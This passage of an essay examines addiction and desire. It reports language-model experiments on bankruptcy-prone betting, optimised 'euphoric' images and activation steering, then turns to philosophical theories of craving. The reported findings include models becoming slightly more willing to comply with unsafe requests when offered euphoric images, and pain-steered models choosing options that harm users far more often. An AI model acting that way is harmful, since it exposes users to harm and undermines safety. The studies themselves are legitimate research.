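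This resembles the way some people chase their losses, but reward during play cannot have caused it, because the dollars were only text, the models' training was over, and each game started afresh. Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" only to describe the pattern of choices.

The models may have been imitating the many stories about gamblers in their training data. To test this, Lee and colleagues added an example of a player who kept raising the stakes. The example increased bankruptcy in only one of six comparisons. This suggests that the models probably do not copy whatever example they see, but it does not rule out imitation of their training data. A better test would keep the odds and payoffs but describe the game as something unfamiliar, without words such as "bet" or "slot machine".

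In two open models, the researchers also found an internal pattern that was stronger in rounds with unusually bold bets. Adding this pattern made the models bet more, but that does not mean they want to gamble. A model that wanted to gamble should choose the slot machine over other tasks and give something up to keep playing.

### Inputs optimised to please

*AI Wellbeing* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) describes the closest thing to a drug for language models. The researchers asked models which of two experiences they preferred, then searched for inputs, called "euphorics", that would win these comparisons. One euphoric is a text describing warm sunlight, freshly baked bread and soft grass under bare feet. Language models have no bodies, so this preference looks more like imitation of human tastes than something the model learned from its own rewards.

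Other euphorics are images that look like coloured static to people. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a guide to the paper, describes how researchers started from noise and adjusted the pixels over 500 steps to raise the model's preference for the image. The models ranked the finished images above at least 97% of a list of 644 written descriptions that included "cancer is cured". They also rated their own mood at 6.5 out of 7 instead of 5.3, although the researchers had optimised only for preference.

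The researchers then tested whether models would seek the images out. Each model had to try four unlabelled options once, and then chose freely among them. The options led to euphoric images, attractive ordinary images, unattractive ones, or images optimised to be disliked. Over 100 rounds, three models chose the euphoric option 61%, 78% and 82% of the time, against 25% for random choice. Exposure did not noticeably harm their performance on standard tests. When the researchers offered the images as a reward, the models became slightly more willing to comply with unsafe requests, usually by less than five percentage points.

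The models kept choosing the images once they knew where to find them, which Fortune (2026) reported as "signs that look like addiction". This is unsurprising, because the experimenters had designed the images to be preferred. Someone who always orders their favorite dish behaves the same way. In addiction, past use changes how much a person wants the drug. The models' parameters stayed fixed, so no such change could carry over to a later conversation. Within a single conversation, researchers could test whether a model will give up more for an image after many exposures than after one.

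The images do show how something can be attractive without ever having been rewarding. No model had received a reward for looking at them, but each scored them highly because of what it had learned from other inputs. The models described the static as kittens, gardens and a smiling woman holding a baby, so the images probably activated associations with things people write about fondly. An image made for one model had little or no effect on others, which suggests its effect also depended on quirks of that model.

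A language model may state a strong preference for an outcome without being motivated to work for it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), models did tasks linked to outcomes they had previously ranked high or low. Judges who did not know which outcome was involved preferred the work linked to the high-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is not reliably better than chance. This gives no sign that the preferred outcomes motivated the models, though the models may already have been doing their best.

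### Whether models seek a good internal state

A model can favour a picture or text because it resembles something people like. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, avoided this confound by changing only the models' internal activity. Their method resembles a standard animal test in which a rat receives a drug in one compartment and later chooses where to spend its time. A model wrote about two zones with meaningless names. They then had it process the same text again while they steered it towards a positive or negative state for one zone only. Finally, they turned the steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue in.

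In five of seven models, positive steering made the zone more attractive and negative steering made it less attractive, although the visible text was identical. When the text described visits by a person called Maya, steering during her visits affected the model's choice about as much, so the effect does not necessarily depend on a memory of the model's own earlier states. The steering seems to have given the zone a value, which the model then used for any visitor.

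Berg and Kaiser also tested versions of one model, OLMo-2-32B, from different stages of its training. Steering barely affected the choices of the version that had learned only to predict text. The effect appeared mainly when the model was trained on pairs of answers with one marked as better. Imitating human text had therefore given the model a representation of good and bad states, and training on preferences taught it to act on that representation. This is some of the best evidence that feedback affects what a model chooses as well as how it writes. However, the feedback was not strictly a reward signal, and a later stage of reinforcement learning slightly weakened the effect.

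In the last experiment, OLMo could control its own steering. The researchers first steered it into a state without telling it what had changed, then gave it one tool that brought the state back and another that removed it. If OLMo sought good states as Pascoli's mice sought stimulation of their dopamine neurons, it should have used the first tool often. It used that tool in 13.5% of conversations after positive steering, not significantly more than the 10% without any earlier steering. But when the researchers imposed full negative steering, OLMo removed the steering on about 35% of turns, compared with 4 to 5% for positive steering and 7% for steering in random directions.

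On this evidence, the model did not wirehead. Removing a bad state looks more like a goal, but steering a model towards distress also changes what it writes and how cautious it is. Calling a tool named "reset" may be part of that change. Berg and Kaiser could rename the tools or swap their functions to see whether the model learned to use whichever one brought relief.

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg steered models with a pattern associated with pain and offered them a button that removed it. They sometimes replaced the button with a fake one that did nothing. A model that wants relief should stop pressing the fake button once it notices that nothing has changed. But the models had first been trained not to deny feeling pain, which may have taught them to act as if they felt it. Jhaveri and colleagues report that the same steering raised the share of choices that harmed the user from 0–4% to 25–75%,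 even when the harmful option offered the model nothing. Seeking relief cannot explain those choices, so the steering must also have changed the model's behaviour more generally.

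## Whether an acquired craving is a new goal

A reinforcement-learning model can predict that someone will take heroin without showing that they want it. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) retells a thought experiment by the philosopher Warren Quinn about a man who turns on every radio he comes across, though he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. A model with a high stored value for turning on radios would predict his behaviour perfectly, but it seems wrong to say that he wants the radios to be on. To explain a new desire, a theory has to say what the desire involves beyond a tendency to act, and how a person who lacked that desire came to have it.

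Philosophers disagree about what that something is, and a single case makes their views easier to compare. Ruth has used heroin for years. She wants it badly, no longer enjoys it, and wishes she didn't want it. Her considered preferences have not shifted toward heroin, so if she has a new goal, it lies in what she pursues.

### Desire as what the brain treats as a reward

The most widely held theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), is that to desire something is to be disposed to act to bring it about. This theory implies that Ruth desires heroin, but also that Quinn's man desires that radios be on. Timothy Schroeder proposed an alternative in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) and developed it with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). On their reward theory, a person desires something for its own sake if their learning system treats it as a reward.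 In one of their examples, a novice dancer steps back at the right moment and his partner smiles. If the smile triggers the kind of learning that makes him more likely to repeat the step, he desired the smile or something it signified, such as his partner's approval.

On this theory, desire normally causes action and pleasure, but they are not part of what desire is. Oddly, this means that a creature unable to move or feel could still have desires if it could represent things and learn in the right way. A review of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a different objection, that Schroeder equates two senses of "reward". In everyday speech, a reward is something a person has deserved or worked for, whereas in learning theory it is whatever drives a certain kind of learning. If the two differ, discoveries about what drives that learning may not reveal what desire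 is.

Drugs complicate the theory because they can trigger the learning signal chemically, even when the brain has registered nothing it treats as a reward. *Addiction, Compulsion, and Persistent Temptation* (Noggle, 2016) explains that Schroeder therefore denies that the resulting motivation is a desire. To the extent that addiction drives people, "they are moved by forces other than desires". Arpaly and Schroeder accept that people like Ruth do desire the drug, but think their motivation is much stronger than the desire. In the worked example of Redish's model, a drug with a reward of 1 had a stored value of about 3.4 after 1,000 doses. Ruth's desire would then have a strength of 1, and the other 2.4 of her motivation would not be desire.

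Arpaly and Schroeder use this gap to explain a common moral judgement. Most people would condemn a parent who left small children in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine, but perhaps not quite as harshly as one who did it to watch football. A reviewer of the later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts this explanation, because a craving may simply be how a very strong unsatisfied desire feels. The objection is fair unless researchers can measure the desire separately from the craving.

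The reward theory also makes it hard to acquire a new desire. Pober imagines a woman who expects to hate frogs' legs, eats them out of politeness and loves them. On the reward theory, she already desired them, or something about their taste, because her brain was ready to treat it as a reward. By the same reasoning, if the effects of Ruth's first dose counted as a reward, she already desired those effects, and heroin was just a new way to get them. Ruth would have a new desire only if her brain began to treat something as a reward for the first time.

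Pober therefore identifies desire with the reward that the learning system predicts, rather than the reward it registers on receipt. On this view, Ruth's desire has the full strength of 3.4, and it began when her brain first learned to predict reward from heroin. Pober's main argument is that people try to get things before they have them, so a response that comes only on receipt is too late to cause the attempt. The argument isn't decisive, because past rewards could have shaped the motivation that acts now.

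Arpaly and Schroeder object that desires, unlike predictions, cannot be false. Pober replies that a belief and a desire can have the same content, such as that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow. The difference is that a person should give up the belief if it rains, but should act on the desire by making it sunny if they can.

### Craving as a desire cut off from judgement

Ruth still wants heroin, though she knows it no longer gives her pleasure. If she had only learned to overestimate its pleasures, she would want it as a means to pleasure, and people usually stop wanting a means once they find that it fails. The philosopher Richard Holton gives the example of someone who wants a clever garlic peeler but loses interest on learning that it doesn't work. Holton and Berridge (2013), in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*, conclude that a craving like Ruth's is an intrinsic desire for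 the drug, which does not depend on expecting to enjoy it or judging it to be good.

They suggest how an animal could form such desires. Whenever it samples a food, one signal adjusts its lasting disposition to want that food. A second signal turns the disposition into an active desire when the animal meets the food again and has an appetite for it. The first signal follows a version of the prediction-error rule:

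new average = old average + (worth of this sample − old average) ÷ number of samples

Suppose three strawberries were worth 4 on average and a fourth is worth 8. The average rises by (8 − 4) ÷ 4 = 1, to 5. Most models treat this average as a prediction. Holton and Berridge hold that it can directly set the strength of the desire, so the animal needs no belief about how good strawberries are.

They propose that dopamine is the first signal, and that the brain credits it to whatever the animal is consuming at the time. A drug that boosts dopamine would therefore create a strong desire for itself, even if it did little good. The desire can also spread to the drug's surroundings. Some people who use cocaine search for white specks that turn out to be sugar or pebbles, and some smokers would rather smoke a nicotine-free cigarette than receive nicotine through a vein.

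The evidence for 'wanting' without 'liking' supports separating desire from pleasure, but it is less clear that Ruth's desire involves no prediction. Her learning system might still predict reward from heroin even though she would say heroin is awful. Holton and Berridge would count such a prediction as a limited kind of belief, and Pober would count it as the desire itself. Better evidence against a change in prediction comes from Cindy Wyvell's experiments, in which extra dopamine made rats press harder for sugar only while they heard a sugar cue.

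Holton and Berridge disagree about when a desire begins. Holton is inclined to think that the rats attracted to the salt lever formed the desire during training and that the sodium shortage then triggered it. Berridge thinks they had only learned that the solution was salty, and that the desire arose with the shortage. They agree that the answer depends on whether the first tastes produced the desire-forming signal. The later finding that salt pushed dopamine activity below its resting level in rats that didn't need salt favours Berridge.

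They argue that drug use gave Ruth a real desire for heroin. They call this desire irrational because a system that normally forms desires for beneficial things formed it without any benefit. But they place craving somewhere between a desire and an intention. It leads Ruth to act unless something stops it, without her weighing it against her other desires.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers goes further in an unpublished draft, *Liking versus Wanting*, arguing that 'wantings' are goals. A habit consists of particular movements, but someone who craves a drug and can't inject it will readily snort it instead, and may carry out an elaborate plan to obtain it. According to Carruthers, people form goals in two ways. They can imagine their options and choose the one that seems best, or a cue can create a goal directly, based on value stored from past rewards. The second route would explain how Ruth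 can set out to buy heroin while expecting nothing good from it. Carruthers also describes the milder case of deciding to stop playing solitaire, then starting another game without expecting to enjoy it.

Flexible pursuit is good evidence that Ruth represents heroin as an outcome and acts to get it. But Carruthers's claim that new intrinsic goals commonly form this way is weaker than it sounds. A rat that sees a chain and sets about getting food has adopted a goal at that moment, but it has pursued food before. The direct route also relies on earlier reward, so it can't produce a first desire for something that has never brought reward.

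Carruthers also cites an experiment in which people judged a word's meaning after seeing one shape and counted its syllables after seeing another. When the shape for the other task appeared first, too briefly for them to see it, they were slower and made more mistakes. The researchers had already given them both tasks, so the hidden shape probably reactivated a goal rather than creating one. Similarly, when a syringe sets off Ruth's craving today, it reactivates a goal she acquired years ago.

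### Whether craving can be resisted

If Ruth's craving left her no choice, it might seem more like a reflex than a goal. William James quoted a drinker who said he would cross the path of a constantly firing cannon to reach a keg of rum. In *Craving for drugs*, Pickard (2024) argues that craving is not irresistible in this way. To show that craving is irresistible, researchers would need to find that drug use persists whatever happens and that a desire explains why.

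Early experiments with rats seemed to meet the first condition. When rats had unlimited access to cocaine, 90% died within three weeks, apparently because they neglected food and water. But habit could also explain persistent lever pressing, and in later experiments most rats chose sweet water over cocaine. Pickard also thinks people crave drugs for different reasons, and divides cravings into cue-induced, goal-focused and attachment-based. Even if some cravings were irresistible, others might not be.

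Holton and Berridge agree that people can resist craving, although it takes effort. Smokers, for example, wait until a flight is over to smoke. Self-control weakens with stress and tiredness, and it also depends on what people believe. Someone who expects to fail, or who thinks that stopping tomorrow would be just as good, has little reason to make the effort today. If Ruth believes that addiction puts her behaviour beyond her control, that belief may make her less likely to try.

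Among pilots and doctors who would lose their jobs over a positive drug test, 80 to 90% abstain, which shows how much the right incentive can help. Noggle finds the other 10 to 20% more revealing. They too could probably have refused any particular dose, so Noggle uses a weaker sense of "irresistible", in which a person can refuse a desire at any given moment but must eventually satisfy it unless something prevents them. This kind of irresistibility is hard to test if taken literally, because someone who has held out for a year might still give in tomorrow.

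Noggle's explanation of why resistance fails is more useful. People usually lose an impulse as soon as they see that acting on it would be disastrous. A man about to strike a match over a petrol tank doesn't have to fight the temptation once he realises what he is doing. Addictive desires can be unusually persistent, so Ruth may refuse heroin while a police officer is nearby and still have to refuse it an hour later. Such a desire could wear down her resistance without being overwhelming at any one moment, and it would still be a goal.

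### A preference that does not last

George Ainslie denies that addiction needs a special kind of motivation. In *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards* (2024), a commentary in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, he argues that natural selection is too slow to set people's goals directly, so goals must depend on patterns of reward. Drugs reward people in the same way as choices that are good for them, and differ only in the time course of the reward. On this view, a drug has "hijacked" someone only if they prefer it temporarily. If they always preferred it, it would be a normal goal, even if it left them with fewer descendants.

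Ainslie says a preference may be temporary because people overvalue rewards that are close at hand, as when a smoker plans to refuse a cigarette and then smokes it, or because a drug or strong emotion unexpectedly raises their appetite. Suppose that every morning Ruth prefers to stay clean, and every evening she prefers heroin. Ainslie reserves the word "goal" for an objective that survives temporary preferences, so staying clean could be Ruth's goal, but heroin could not. If she preferred heroin at all hours, it would be her goal even if she disliked it.

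This explains how someone can sincerely resolve to stop and then relapse. But if Ruth spends the afternoon working out how to get heroin, she is pursuing it as an outcome, even if she regrets it by morning. We cannot tell from how long the preference lasts whether she wants heroin for its own sake.

Noggle also doubts that impatience can explain addiction. If everyone is equally impatient, impatience can't explain why some people use drugs in moderation and others don't. If people with addictions are more impatient about everything, it is puzzling that some of them spent years training as doctors or pilots. If they are impatient only about drugs, that difference needs explaining. Ainslie's second reason could explain it, since a drug could raise the appetite for that drug in particular. But then the appetite explains more of the addiction than impatience does, and it looks much like the craving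 that Holton and Berridge describe.

Holton and Berridge have another argument against explaining addiction by impatience or mistaken beliefs. People who have been through withdrawal are much more likely to take the drug than people who never started, even though they know how bad addiction is and no longer have withdrawal to fear. If impatience or mistaken beliefs explained addiction, these people should be the least likely to take it. But people who became addicted may have been more vulnerable from the beginning, which weakens the comparison.

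### When a means becomes an end

Ruth may have first taken heroin to fit in with friends, whom she no longer sees. In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport used the term "functional autonomy" for motives that outlive their original purpose. One of his examples is a sailor who went to sea to earn a living. He is now a wealthy banker but still longs for the sea.

Stored value can explain the banker's longing for the sea as long as he stays ashore. Suppose each voyage led to pay worth 1, and a discount factor of 0.9 gave the sea a value of 0.9. Nothing corrects that value while he isn't sailing. If he sails again without pay, the outcome depends on how he learns. The table compares a planner who cares only about pay, two learners with stored values, and a man who finds the sea rewarding in itself. The learner who keeps a running average uses Holton and Berridge's rule and has already made 1,000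 paid voyages.

| Unpaid voyages | Planner | Stored value, learning rate 0.1 | Stored value, running average | Sea itself rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 22 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

The planner loses interest as soon as he knows there is no pay. With a fixed learning rate, the value falls almost to zero after a few dozen voyages. The running average falls much more slowly because each new voyage is only one of more than a thousand. This fits Holton and Berridge's remark that a well-established desire weakens very slowly after someone stops liking its object. Someone who watched the banker for a year could easily conclude that he loved the sea for itself.

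A stored value amounts to wanting something for its own sake in one sense, but not in a stricter one. A model-free learner's value for the sea contains no information about pay, so he does not go to sea in order to earn, and in that sense his desire is already intrinsic. But the desire came from the pay and will eventually fade without it, so in the stricter sense the sea has not become an end.

Haas defends a theory on which desiring something means attributing reward or expected value to it, below the level of conscious thought. Wanting coffee and wanting to grind the beans both count as desires on this theory, so it does not by itself identify when a means becomes an end. In the stricter sense, a means becomes an end only when it produces reward on its own, as when being at sea becomes rewarding without the pay. Temporal-difference learning doesn't explain this change, because it takes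 the reward as given.

Unlike the banker, Ruth keeps testing her stored value. Each disappointing dose should lower it, and with a fixed learning rate it would soon fall almost to zero. If the value is instead a running average over thousands of doses, it could last for years without any special effect of the drug. If it isn't, something must keep restoring the value or add to its pull, such as a dopamine surge, heightened 'wanting' or relief from withdrawal. If it is relief, heroin is a new means to Ruth's old goal of feeling better.

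Some patients who take medication that blocks the effects of heroin use heroin anyway. A blocked dose should bring little pleasure or relief, and release little of the dopamine that heroin normally does. If their craving faded after a few such doses, it probably depended on one of those effects. If it lasted through hundreds, relief would be an unlikely explanation, and the main candidates would be a running average of past rewards that changes very slowly and a desire for heroin itself.
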